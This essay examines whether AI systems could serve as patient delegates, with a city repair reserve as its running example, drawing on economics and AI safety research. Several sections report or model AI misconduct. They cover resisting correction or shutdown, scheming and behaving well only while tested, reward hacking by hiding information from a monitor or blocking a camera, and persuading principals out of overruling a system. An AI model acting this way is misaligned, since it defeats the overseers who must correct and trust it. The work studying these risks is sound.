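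Larger models more reliably choose an investment that pays out by a stated deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave each of 30 models 960 versions of an investment choice. One option paid 20,000 dollars in six months, and the other paid 100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars in ten years. Some versions included a deadline by which the money had to be available. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the six-month option met it. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose that option in these cases. Qwen3-4B chose it 24 per cent of the time, and a newer variant, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, mostly picked whichever option was listed first.

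A model can pass this test with little understanding of time. The Claude models behaved as if they followed a simple rule, choosing the short option for any horizon under ten years.

Without a deadline, there is no right answer, so the choice shows what a model does by default. The table lists how often each model chose the ten-year option.

| Model | Ten-year option listed second (%) | Ten-year option listed first (%) |
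|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92 | 100 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly picked whichever option came second, so its choosing the ten-year option 55 per cent of the time overall is not good evidence of a moderate preference for it. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 do seem to lean towards the long term.

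This test can't show how strongly AI systems favour waiting, because even with the smallest ten-year payment, waiting is the better choice for anyone who discounts at less than about 18 per cent a year. Stern and Nordhaus would both have waited, and a city choosing a delegate for its water mains needs to know which of their discount rates the delegate's is closer to.

Buchanan and Foster found a similar weakness in attitudes to risk. The 12 models they studied ranked investments sensibly, and all were risk averse. But the strength of a model's preference between two investments could change when an obviously worse third one was added to the list, and moving an option to another position could change how much the model valued it.

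### What a prompt can change

Instructions matter more because models do not respond to them predictably. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model at which of eight questions it would switch to waiting. They used the answer to calculate a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. Then they told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured the difference.

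Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both of which reason before answering, came close to the largest possible shift. These two models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while GPT-4o's answers to the same question were scattered. Telling any of the 12 models that it was a person living in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference.

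GPT-4o's results are a good reason to distrust any single test. In He, Shorrer and Xia's experiment with tokens, it was far more patient than people. Its choices followed a smooth hyperbolic curve in *Utility Engineering* but were close to random here. The versions and questions differed, but users can't be expected to know which version and wording they are getting.

The character a model is told to play can have a very large effect on how long it waits for a reward. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) tests Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a text version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one sweet now or get two by waiting. The model chose to wait or eat in each of 20 simulated minutes, and it waited to the end in 76 per cent of 19,200 runs. When the prompt made it a child, its odds of eating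 in any given minute were 66 times its odds as an adult. When its character craved sweets, the odds were about 30 times those for a character who was indifferent to them. When the prompt gave neither an age nor a craving, the model waited to the end in nearly every run.

The model's patience depended on the character it was playing, and whoever writes the prompt chooses that character. A model that plays an impatient child when asked to is not at fault. Manakina and colleagues also expected that making the model question itself before each decision would help it wait, but this raised its odds of giving in by 42 per cent.

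### Finding the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tried to find where a model's time preference is located and change it directly. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which processes text in a series of layers and is small enough to examine in detail. One method copied internal signals between a run in which the model chose the short-term option and a run in which it chose the long-term one. If copying a signal changes the choice, the part of the model that produced the signal contributes to that choice. Four methods pointed to roughly the same region, layers 17 to 35, with one component in layer 24 especially important.

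One direction in the model's internal signals separates short-term from long-term thinking. Adding a multiple of it while the model was running steered the model without retraining. At layer 22, this raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. It also shifted longer answers from dealing with emergencies to strategic planning, and steering in the opposite direction had the opposite effect. Past a certain strength, steering made the quality of the text worse.

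The paper calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right. The steering experiments covered only one small model. The region also carried information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so it isn't a dedicated patience module. The preference could be read most accurately at layer 26, but steering worked best in layers 19 to 22. A monitor could therefore track the preference accurately at a layer where changing it has little effect.

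Rios-Sialer and colleagues hope that developers will eventually monitor this signal during important decisions and correct it if it drifts. That would be a better check than anyone has on a central banker's preferences. But an operator who can make the system more patient can also make it less patient, and outsiders would not see the change. This matters because Rogoff's banker is useful only if her preferences are hard to change once people have relied on them.

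### Is the delegate's type known?

Most of the models in these studies have no stable level of patience. The largest models tend to favor the long term when nothing in the question points the other way, but nobody could state their discount rates to within several percentage points. The tests cover models only up to about GPT-5.4, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Economists who have studied bankers with uncertain preferences assume that each banker's preferences are fixed but unknown to the public. People can learn these preferences by watching what the banker does. A model whose answer depends on the order of the options is harder to learn about, because its answers to one wording of a question are weak evidence of how it will answer another.

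A principal can reduce this problem by limiting the model to one narrow job. A system that manages a repair reserve faces the same kind of decision every year, with the same instructions. The council can test it thousands of times before appointing it, far more than a central banker would accept. *EconEvals* (2025) suggests how to report such tests. It gives a patience score, a reliability score that shows whether the model chooses consistently, and a competence score from a similar task with a single clear goal. Without the competence score, apparent patience could be the result of poor arithmetic.

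The council could also put the discount rate in the instructions and have the system calculate with it, so that the system's own patience matters less. The council would still have to check that the system uses the rate. One test is to list the same two water mains in both orders, with the deadlines and costs unchanged, and see whether the system picks the same one to repair first.

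## Short horizons as a safety measure against patience as a remedy

Many AI safety researchers would rather nobody built the kind of patient agent that a city might want for looking after its neglected water mains. They favour myopia, which means training a system to care only about near-term results by giving it no reward for effects beyond a short window. A system that cares about distant results has more to gain from acquiring resources, influencing its overseers and avoiding correction, because the benefits of doing so come later.

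### How patience raises the value of control

Suppose a council wants to change the aims of the system that manages its repair reserve. The system could prevent the change, but the effort and risk would lower its payoff by 5. Keeping its present aims would add 1 a year to its payoff for 30 years, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, those gains are worth 14.9 today, so the system does better by resisting. With a factor of 0.7 they are worth only 2.3, so it lets the council go ahead.

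A patient official made a similar calculation when she chose not to cancel patents, because she cared about losing the public's trust. So patience can make a delegate keep its promises and also make it cling to its position. A capable AI system might be able to abolish its principal's power to overrule it. Lohmann's central banker could not do this, though she could give way to the government or provoke an override.

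*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the point without discounting. If a system must keep running for some time to reach a goal, switching it off early makes the goal harder to reach, whatever the goal is. The only other assumption is that the system counts this as a loss. The loss is smaller if a successor with the same aims takes over, but that doesn't help a council that wants to change the aims.

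Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a situation $s$ as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a set of rewards drawn at random, $\gamma$ is the discount factor per step, and $V^*_R$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from $s$ onwards. The formula leaves out $R(s)$ because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the fraction turns the total into an average per step.

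Suppose an agent can either enter an "off" state permanently or walk down a corridor and settle in one of three rooms. The off state and each room give a random reward between 0 and 1 per step. The off state has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw. The corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three.

Switching off is the best choice if its reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)h + \gamma m$, where $h$ is the corridor's reward and $m$ is the best room's reward. The table shows how often that happens.

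| Discount factor per step | Switching off is best, 3 rooms (%) | Switching off is best, 99 rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.9 | 27.5 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 25 | 1 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0 considers only the next step, so the off state and the corridor are equally likely to be better. At a factor of 1, only the final destination matters, so the agent prefers shutdown only if the off state is better than every room. Lowering the discount factor therefore weakens the tendency to avoid shutdown, but in this example only a factor of 0 removes it.

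The proof works by rearranging rewards and does not depend on random draws. If a set of rewards makes the off state best at a discount factor of 1, swapping the off state's reward with that of any room makes that room best. There are three rooms, so most rearrangements of the same rewards favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments of this kind, agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

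Their theorems cover only optimal agents in finite environments, and "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although developers choose rewards for a purpose. Their claim that very patient agents would accumulate resources at other people's expense is a conjecture. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) dropped the optimality requirement and found similar tendencies in a wide range of decision procedures.

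In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such results justify fears of catastrophe. He argues that even if power would help agents achieve many goals, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

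Thorstad also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give people tumours to speed up its research. It refused. This shows that the model understands the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence of how a system would behave after long training on a reward that ignores the objection. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the power-seeking argument, but points out that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others, so a tendency to seek power often doesn't help to predict what an agent will do.

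These objections are less reassuring about a delegate deliberately made patient. The council has picked a goal that depends on the next 30 years, rather than a random one. Reassurance then has to come mostly from Thorstad's point about other values. In the example, the council's right to change its mind would outweigh the gain from resisting only if the system also valued that right at more than 9.9.

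### Why tests and short episodes may not be enough

In 2024 Michael Cohen and four co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argued in *Science* that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They meant systems that choose plans by their expected effect on a goal over a long period. Such an agent could gain by taking control of whatever determines its reward, and safety tests might not reveal this danger. An agent that notices it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test ends, and a test that gave it a real chance to do harm would itself be dangerous.

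The more patient an agent is, the more reason it has to delay misbehavior. Suppose an agent can gain 10 by misbehaving during a test, or 12 by waiting a year until nobody is checking. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the later gain is worth 11.4 now, so the agent waits and passes the test. With a factor of 0.7, it is worth 8.4, so the agent misbehaves during the test and the testers catch it.

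Developers can't guarantee a short horizon just by ending each training episode early, because a system may learn a goal that extends beyond the episode. Suppose developers train the reserve manager on simulated single years. A system that only wants sound mains at the end of the year may act just like one that wants them sound for ever, and so earn the same reward. Training penalises the longer goal whenever it leads the system to give up reward within the episode. But a system with the longer goal that understood its training could earn full reward for now to keep training from changing that goal.

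Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in a 2023 report on AI systems that scheme against their developers. He estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that ordinary training methods would produce such a system, if the systems being trained had clear goals and were sophisticated enough to scheme. His estimate is a personal judgement, and nobody has a good way to check it yet.

### What a short horizon costs

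Suppose lining a water main costs 3 million now and prevents 6 million of damage ten years from now, but only if done within five years, before corrosion has gone too far. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the benefit is worth 4.9 million today. A system with a three-year horizon counts the cost but not the benefit, so it advises against lining the main. The damage falls within its horizon only in year seven, when lining no longer works.

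A delegate with a short horizon is less likely to work against its principal, but it does not correct the principal's impatience. If a council puts off repairs until after the next election, such a delegate would also recommend delay, and its calculations would make that advice look more authoritative.

### Foresight from an overseer

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method that tries to combine a short horizon with foresight from another source. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Reward hacking is harder to detect when it takes several steps, none of which would achieve much alone.

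Where ordinary training counts future rewards too, MONA trains the system to choose the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises only

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the lining example $r^I$ is −3 and a patient overseer adds 4.9, so the system learns to line the main. What actually happens in ten years never affects its reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to influence later situations or later rewards. It does have an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a bad action look good to the overseer.

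The MONA paper tests its method in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Its prompt made it start as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less of the same reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

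The loan test was about hidden information. The model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to lend from the rewritten text. In the invented data, the right decision always matched nationality but matched cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its score fell sharply when the researchers switched the nationality label. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and switching the label made little difference to its score.

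In the last test, an agent on a small grid earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it detected a box going in. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and push in both boxes, while an agent that optimised one step at a time, with good approval, pushed in one box as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the results the team released for a neural-network version of this test, ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5 per cent of the time and MONA never did.

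MONA reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so a system trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They also say MONA doesn't prevent bad behaviour that takes only one step, such as flattering a user.

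### How far the overseer can see

Under MONA, the system is only as farsighted as its overseer. A present-biased overseer who halves the value of everything later would give lining the main an approval score of 2.5 instead of 4.9. The total is then −0.5, so the system learns to leave the main unlined. McCallum complained that contracts for central bankers only relocate the motive for inconsistency. MONA similarly moves the need for patience to whoever gives the approval.

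An overseer who rates examples during training does so months before the council has to find the money, so her present bias does less harm than if she had to approve each repair in an election year. An overseer can also put far more effort into approval than a quick rating requires. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that she could set up a prediction market or commission research into an action's likely effects.

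But better predictions bring back some of the danger. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it. In one experiment, the team based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The model soon learned to hide the nationality from the monitor again, because summaries that contained it led to better decisions.

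This is a problem for anyone who wants a patient delegate, because the obvious way to teach patience is to reward good outcomes years later. Even simulated outcomes raise the problem. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing human raters the simulated results of a model's advice before they judged it, which should make models less likely to flatter. Farquhar and colleagues think it safer to rely on the overseer's own predictions and deal with flattery in other ways.

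Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the perfect approval used in the grid test with simple models that learned to predict good and bad behaviour. His best version never hacked the reward, but it did what he wanted only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. He trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. As he acknowledges, a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result mainly shows that good approval is hard to build even for a toy problem on a 4-by-4 board.

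### When the agent sees further than its principal

If the system does look further ahead than the council, it can steer the council without hiding anything or refusing an order. Novikov (2026) calls this the "role-exchange effect" in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of incentive theory. A farsighted agent departs from the plan early because it expects this to change what a short-sighted principal will ask for later.

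Suppose a council sets its repair plan one year at a time and tells the system to fix ten leaks. The system fixes six and spends the rest of the budget on a survey of the mains, which costs the city 4 in extra leakage. The next year, the council reads the survey and orders a replacement programme worth 12 more than another round of leak repairs. The city is better off by 8, but the system has in effect chosen the second year's policy.

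In the example Novikov reports, the manoeuvre benefits both sides, but in other cases it might not. If the system had learned to prefer large replacement programmes for their own sake, it would have the same reason to order the survey even when repairing leaks would be better value. The council would have trouble telling the two cases apart because it looks at one year at a time.

According to Novikov, the effect does not arise if the agent's rewards depend on its whole record. For example, the council could reward the system in the second year only if it had also carried out the first year's plan. This rule would stop the useful survey as well as the harmful one. Training the system one step at a time has a similar result, because the system would gain nothing from next year's instructions. The survey would then happen only if an overseer saw its value and approved it.

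Adding a little foresight can also make things worse. In another of the survey's examples, someone who looks just one period ahead sees the gain from breaking the plan but not the punishment that follows a period later. So giving a system a medium horizon isn't necessarily a safe compromise between a short and a long one.

### Models that run for longer

In 2026 the leading AI developers described models that could work on their own for many hours, and expected them to take on longer tasks. Some also reported that agents had bypassed restrictions during tests or training, and paused some of their own work while they improved controls. The developers mostly treated longer running times as a gain in capability, and said little about how much weight a model should give to the distant future.

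A model can spend ten hours on a programming task without placing any value on what happens afterwards. But long tasks create pressure to train on longer episodes, because the reward for a finished project comes at the end. Developers may therefore lengthen their models' horizons for commercial reasons, without deciding that the models should be more patient. Farquhar and colleagues point out that longer episodes also make oversight harder, since the system has more chances to tamper with the tools people use to check it and can reach situations its overseers have never seen.

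### Patient values without long-range planning

The arguments about power apply mainly to systems that give weight to distant results, plan far ahead and can act on the world. In principle, a developer can build a patient system that does not plan. For example, a spreadsheet that ranks repairs at a discount rate of 2 per cent gives weight to the state of the mains in 2055 but makes no plans.

The separation is hard to maintain in a general-purpose system. If a system can plan and cares about the mains in 2055, it has a reason to plan for them, and a good plan might include influencing who sits on the council. A developer who wants only the patience therefore has to limit what training rewards, as MONA does, or what the system can do. The city could limit its reserve manager to one decision a year from a fixed list, with no control over its own budget and no private contact with councillors.

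Treating present bias doesn't require much long-range planning. The reserve manager has to give later years their proper weight and refuse withdrawals outside the published purposes. It can do both one decision at a time, and can refuse a withdrawal today without planning to be in charge next year.

The reputation remedy for the expectations problem does need a delegate that looks ahead. Barro and Gordon's official keeps inflation low because she foresees the later losses that breaking her promise would bring. A system trained one step at a time does not take later losses into account, so people would have to trust its rule instead. They can do that only if the rule is public and outsiders can see a breach, which are the conditions Kydland and Prescott wanted for governments' rules.

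A manager that doesn't plan ahead also can't stop a council from undermining the reserve indirectly. The council might borrow against the reserve, and the manager would keep refusing withdrawals as instructed while the debt grew. A human trustee who saw this coming might spend two years warning voters. Few people would want an AI system to plan a political campaign, even for a good cause, so a city that chose the safer, short-horizon system would have to watch for such workarounds itself.

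## Where the central bank comparison fails for general-purpose AI

The case for a patient delegate rests mostly on central banks. A central banker has one job, while a general-purpose assistant may help the same person with a recipe, a pension and a dispute with a landlord. Some differences between the two are harmless or repairable, but others defeat the argument.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compared AI systems with independent public agencies, which, like AI systems, know more than their overseers and may drift from their original purpose. His lessons from administrative law are to give the system a limited purpose, require it to state its real reasons, let the public comment and keep the most serious decisions for people. He thought AI might be easier to inspect than human officials. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave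 New World in Finance*, is much less hopeful. An ordinary principal doesn't know what her agent knows or how hard he works, but with AI, Brunnermeier argues, the decision rule itself is hidden. Neither author considers whether Rogoff's banker is a good model for a general-purpose assistant, so the point-by-point comparison below doesn't come from either paper.

### One job and one number

A central bank with an inflation target has a published number that it either hits or misses. In *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023) argue that this picture is too flattering because nobody has seen the supposed contract between a government and its central bank, and because central banks pursue so many "sub-objectives" that they end up writing their own rules. The first objection doesn't hold for New Zealand, which signed and published its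 agreement, but central banks do pursue sub-objectives.

Rogoff's remedy requires only that the mandate make clear to everyone the direction of the error. Discretion produces too much inflation, whereas the users of a general assistant err in different directions. Suppose one user spends €100 a month more than her own long-run plan, and another, a retired man afraid of running out of money, spends €100 less than his. An assistant that nudges everyone to spend €100 less a month brings her back to her plan but leaves him €200 below his. If the harm grows with the square of the deviation from the plan, as in the inflation model, the total harm doubles.

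The central bank comparison fails for an assistant with a single built-in level of patience, because users err in different directions. The assistant could learn which way each user errs, but it would need to know her long-run plan, and users have no such plan for most requests. The comparison can be made to work for a savings account or a repair fund, because the owner can write the plan down.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result in general terms. A principal is willing to hand an agent any decision that might come up only if, on learning exactly what the agent believed and wanted, she would share its preferences between every pair of options. Hardly any real delegate would meet this condition. If she hands over only one kind of decision, the agent's views can differ from hers much more.

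In one example, the principal thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent. The agent forecasts either 60 or 40 per cent, and she knows these forecasts are far too cautious, because it always rains after the higher one and never after the lower one. Someone will offer her a bet that pays 1 if it rains. At a price of 0.50, her expected gain is zero if she decides for herself and 0.25 if the agent decides. At 0.90, the agent refuses a bet that she would take if she heard a forecast of 60 per cent. But without the forecast she wouldn't have bet at that price either, so she loses nothing by delegating.

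### Choices that only the delegate has

Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's reach, meaning the options open to it. They imagine Alice and Bob, who have the same beliefs and values and open a box only if they expect not to lose by it. Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.9. Bob earns more because he has access to better boxes, although he decides no better than Alice.

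Reach can also hurt the principal. Suppose the two extra boxes each cost Alice 6 and Bob earns a commission for opening them. If he decides for her, she loses an average of 2 on boxes she would never have come across on her own.

The law limits a central banker's tools, even after the bond purchases since 2008, so being clever gives her few new options. A general-purpose assistant has many more because it can open accounts, borrow and negotiate. If a user only wants to save €200 a month, it might notice that she can borrow at 3 per cent and invest at an expected 5, and leave her with a risky debt. Patience makes this worse because a patient assistant gives more weight to distant gains. Limiting what the assistant may do, as well as what it should aim for, would fix this but make it less general.

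### A career or a test

A central banker's career can mislead people about her preferences, but 20 years of strict decisions are hard to fake. A language model has no such career, so people judge it by tests. These tests have already shown how unstable a model's preferences can be, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models complied more, or hid what they had done, when they had cues that someone was watching. The experimenters set out to provoke this behaviour, and nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use. He therefore concludes only that if a model can tell a test from real work, passing the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real work.

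The more tests a model recognises, the weaker the evidence from passing them. Suppose a model is equally likely to have the right or the wrong priorities, and with the wrong ones it behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. If it recognises every test, it passes a thousand of them whichever priorities it has, so the probability that they are right stays at one half. Suppose instead that it recognises 99 tests in 100 and, with the wrong priorities, has a one in two chance of failing each of the others. About ten of the thousand tests then go unrecognised, and its chance of passing all ten is about one in a thousand. Testers therefore need only a few cases that the model can't distinguish from real work.

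That fix is easier for a narrow job. A council can build tests from its own past repair decisions, in the same format as this year's. Nobody can build such tests for everything people ask a general assistant. Asking the model about its own priorities doesn't help much because, as Brunnermeier points out, its account of itself comes from the same opaque process as its decisions.

### The developer is a principal too

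A central bank serves one country, whose government appoints its head and whose legislature can change the law that governs it. An AI assistant answers to the company that built it as well as to its user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) calls the developer "a third person in the room", which ordinary agency relationships lack.

The developer has aims of its own. Suppose an assistant refuses to release a user's savings, and she cancels her €20-a-month subscription a year early. The developer loses €240 and gains nothing from the €2,000 that a firm assistant would save her, so it has a financial incentive to make the assistant give in.

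Referees of Rogoff's 1985 paper objected, he later recalled, that the government could remove central bank independence whenever convenient. He answered that an independent institution creates friction, which may be enough. Friction of this kind kept Lisa Cook in office for more than an extra year. A developer changing a model faces hardly any friction, so little deters it from the kind of override Lohmann describes.

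Punishing the assistant does not work either. Walsh's contract depends on someone who minds losing pay or the job. *How to Count AIs* (2026) assumes that capable agents will respond to sanctions, but points out that a sanction has no deterrent effect if it falls on a different AI. After an update, it may be unclear whether the offender still exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh propose either tying each agent to a legally responsible human or making it a legal person with assets that a court can seize. No register of AI agents exists yet to support either proposal. For now, tying agents to humans seems much more practical.

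Delegation fails if the user needs protection from the developer, because the developer controls the model. A large customer could solve this by contract, for example by requiring a fixed version of the model and its own consent to any change, but an individual subscriber lacks the bargaining power to get such terms.

Serving millions of people in different countries is less of a problem, because an assistant can follow a different plan for each user, whereas a central bank sets one interest rate for everyone. The danger comes from defaults that users share. If an update led 50 million users to save €200 more a month, consumer spending would fall by €10 billion a month, possibly during a recession, and no electorate would have agreed to it.

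### Persuading the people who can overrule it

A central banker mostly reaches the public through journalists, and anyone can later compare her promises with actual prices. But an assistant talks to each user privately and at little cost. Brunnermeier argues that because people have written so much about themselves, models can learn to anticipate people better than people can anticipate models.

Persuasion matters more for a patient assistant than for most others, because it is the assistant's only way to influence a user who can overrule it. Suppose withdrawing her savings would bring the user a benefit of 12 and cost her a penalty of 10. If the assistant convinces her that the benefit is only 8, she will leave the money where it is, and the assistant won't have refused anything. This helps her if she was about to buy something on impulse, but not if she needed the money to fix a broken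 boiler.

A delegate with a narrow task, such as setting interest rates, can publish its decisions in a fixed form and never converse with its principal. A general-purpose assistant can't do the same, because it can't help a user stick to her plan without persuading her. But that persuasion also shapes the judgement she uses to decide whether to overrule the assistant. An assistant that valued staying in control would have a reason to abuse this influence.

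### When nobody's expectations matter

A conservative banker helps by lowering expected inflation, but many tasks that people give to AI involve no such expectations. Nobody changes their behaviour because a homeowner might buy the 30-year roof. This makes delegation easier, since the homeowner's assistant works just as well in secret, while a banker's strictness works only if the public knows about it.

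The exceptions are tasks in which other people act on what they expect the system to do. Suppose a contractor bids 10 to repair a bridge, expecting to ask for 3 more when the work is half done. Replacing him then would cost the city an extra 5, so it pays, and a perfectly patient system would too. If contractors know that the system cannot approve such increases, they have to bid what the job will cost. As in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, the city's gain comes from the system's known inflexibility and has little to do with its patience.

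### Language models as rate-setters

Researchers have used language models to simulate central bankers, though mostly to predict real decisions. *MiniFed* (2024) was an early example. In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) had model agents debate and vote on American interest rates. The agents' decisions matched the Federal Reserve's 93.75 per cent of the time in 2023 and 2024. The Fed's committee holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so this would correspond to 15 correct predictions out of 16.

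In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) ran a much larger test, covering 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. Twelve GPT-4o agents each played a real committee member. Each received that member's biography and policy leanings, and the economic data available at the time. The agents discussed the economy, then said which rate they favoured. The chair proposed a rate, which passed if fewer than half dissented. Otherwise the committee adopted the median of the members' preferred rates.

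| Method | Average error, all meetings (points) | Correct on rise, cut or hold (%) | Average error when the Fed moved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 0.083 | 90.8 | 0.128 |
| Same opinions, mechanical voting model | 0.075 | 93.1 | 0.136 |
| Always predict no change | 0.126 | 66.1 | 0.370 |
| Simple formula based on economic data | 0.396 | 28.4 | 0.350 |

The model might have memorised the answers. When asked directly, it gave the correct decision for 97 per cent of the meetings. But its errors were about as large for the 22 meetings after its training data ended as for those before, and it did badly on some famous emergency meetings whose outcomes it had memorised. Forecasts made in advance are a better check, and so far they have gone less well. An earlier version predicted a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, but the Fed changed nothing at either meeting. The corrected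 version gets both right, but only in hindsight.

Even perfect prediction of the Fed's decisions would not make these agents good central bankers. They started each meeting from the actual interest rate, so their own choices never affected the economy, and copying the Fed's mistakes would have counted as correct.

Kazinnik and Sinclair's experiments on the committee itself are more useful here. In them, a president demanded a rate a full point below the current one. When only the chair gave in, the other members outvoted him and the result hardly changed. When the president made the demand publicly, the committee moved about a tenth of the way towards it, although the demand contained no economic information. It moved about as far when he demanded a rise. Rogoff's banker is supposed to ignore such demands, so an AI delegate should probably not have access to the news.

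Telling the committee to care only about inflation raised rates by about 0.06 points per meeting in 2021 and 2022. Replacing four of its twelve members had a far larger effect. In a scenario with rising unemployment and stubborn inflation, rates ended the year 1.68 points higher with four strict newcomers than with four lenient ones. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one built up over four meetings in a different scenario, but they suggest that a written mandate may not constrain a language model much.

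They also fit Rogoff's view that the choice of person is what counts. But in this simulation a "person" is a description in a prompt, and whoever runs the system can replace four of them in a minute. Leaving out the descriptions wouldn't make the system neutral. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) tested how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judge economic policies, and he argues that they lean left.

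A panel of agents also does little to guard against a poor model, because twelve copies of one model share the same blind spots, even if their different biographies lead them to disagree. Removing the discussion among the agents slightly improved Kazinnik and Sinclair's forecasts.

### A delegate narrow enough for the comparison

The best reply to all this is that central banks are narrow delegates too, so the comparison should be with narrow AI systems. Even a satire, Platformonomics' *Bringing the Federal Reserve into the Agentic Era* (2026), gives its imaginary AI chair of the Fed a 2 per cent inflation target, open source code and a confirmation vote in the Senate. For the city with a repair reserve of 300 million, the terms might look like this:

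| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Set the yearly payment into the reserve, and approve or refuse withdrawals for mains, drains and bridges |
| Target | At most 10 per cent of mains past their rated life by 2036, and never less than 120 million in the reserve |
| Patience | A discount rate of 2 per cent, set by the council and applied by a formula |
| Information | Inspection records, accounts and repair prices, with no news and no messages from councillors |
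| Term of office | Eight years with one fixed version of the model, and no changes without the consent of the council and the auditor |
| Override | A public vote with published reasons, taking effect after 90 days, or at once for up to 10 million in an emergency |
| Audit | Engineers with no ties to the supplier rerun every decision and inspect a sample of the mains |
| Suspension | Last year's payment continues and withdrawals need a public vote |

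The figures are illustrative, but each provision addresses one of the problems above. Economists already specify a delegate's patience in their simulations. The central bank in *Tax Credits and Household Behavior* (2024), for example, has explicit numbers for its discount factor, inflation target and weight on output.

The 90-day delay protects the reserve before an election. A council that wants 20 million for a tax cut has to vote for it in public three months before the money arrives, which gives opponents time to object. The emergency limit lets the council repair a collapsed bridge in the meantime. Eight years would usually span two council elections.

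Auditors need a standard that doesn't come from the system. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent's loss as the value of the mandate's preferred action minus the value of the agent's actual action, both measured by the mandate. If the mandate's formula values its preferred payment of 30 million at 12 and the system's choice of 24 million at 10.5, the loss is 1.5. The auditor can publish that number every year, much as a statistics office publishes inflation.

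A spreadsheet could do much of this. The AI model would be useful for estimating the condition of pipes that nobody has dug up and for judging whether an unusual request falls within the mandate. If it does neither well, the city should use the spreadsheet.

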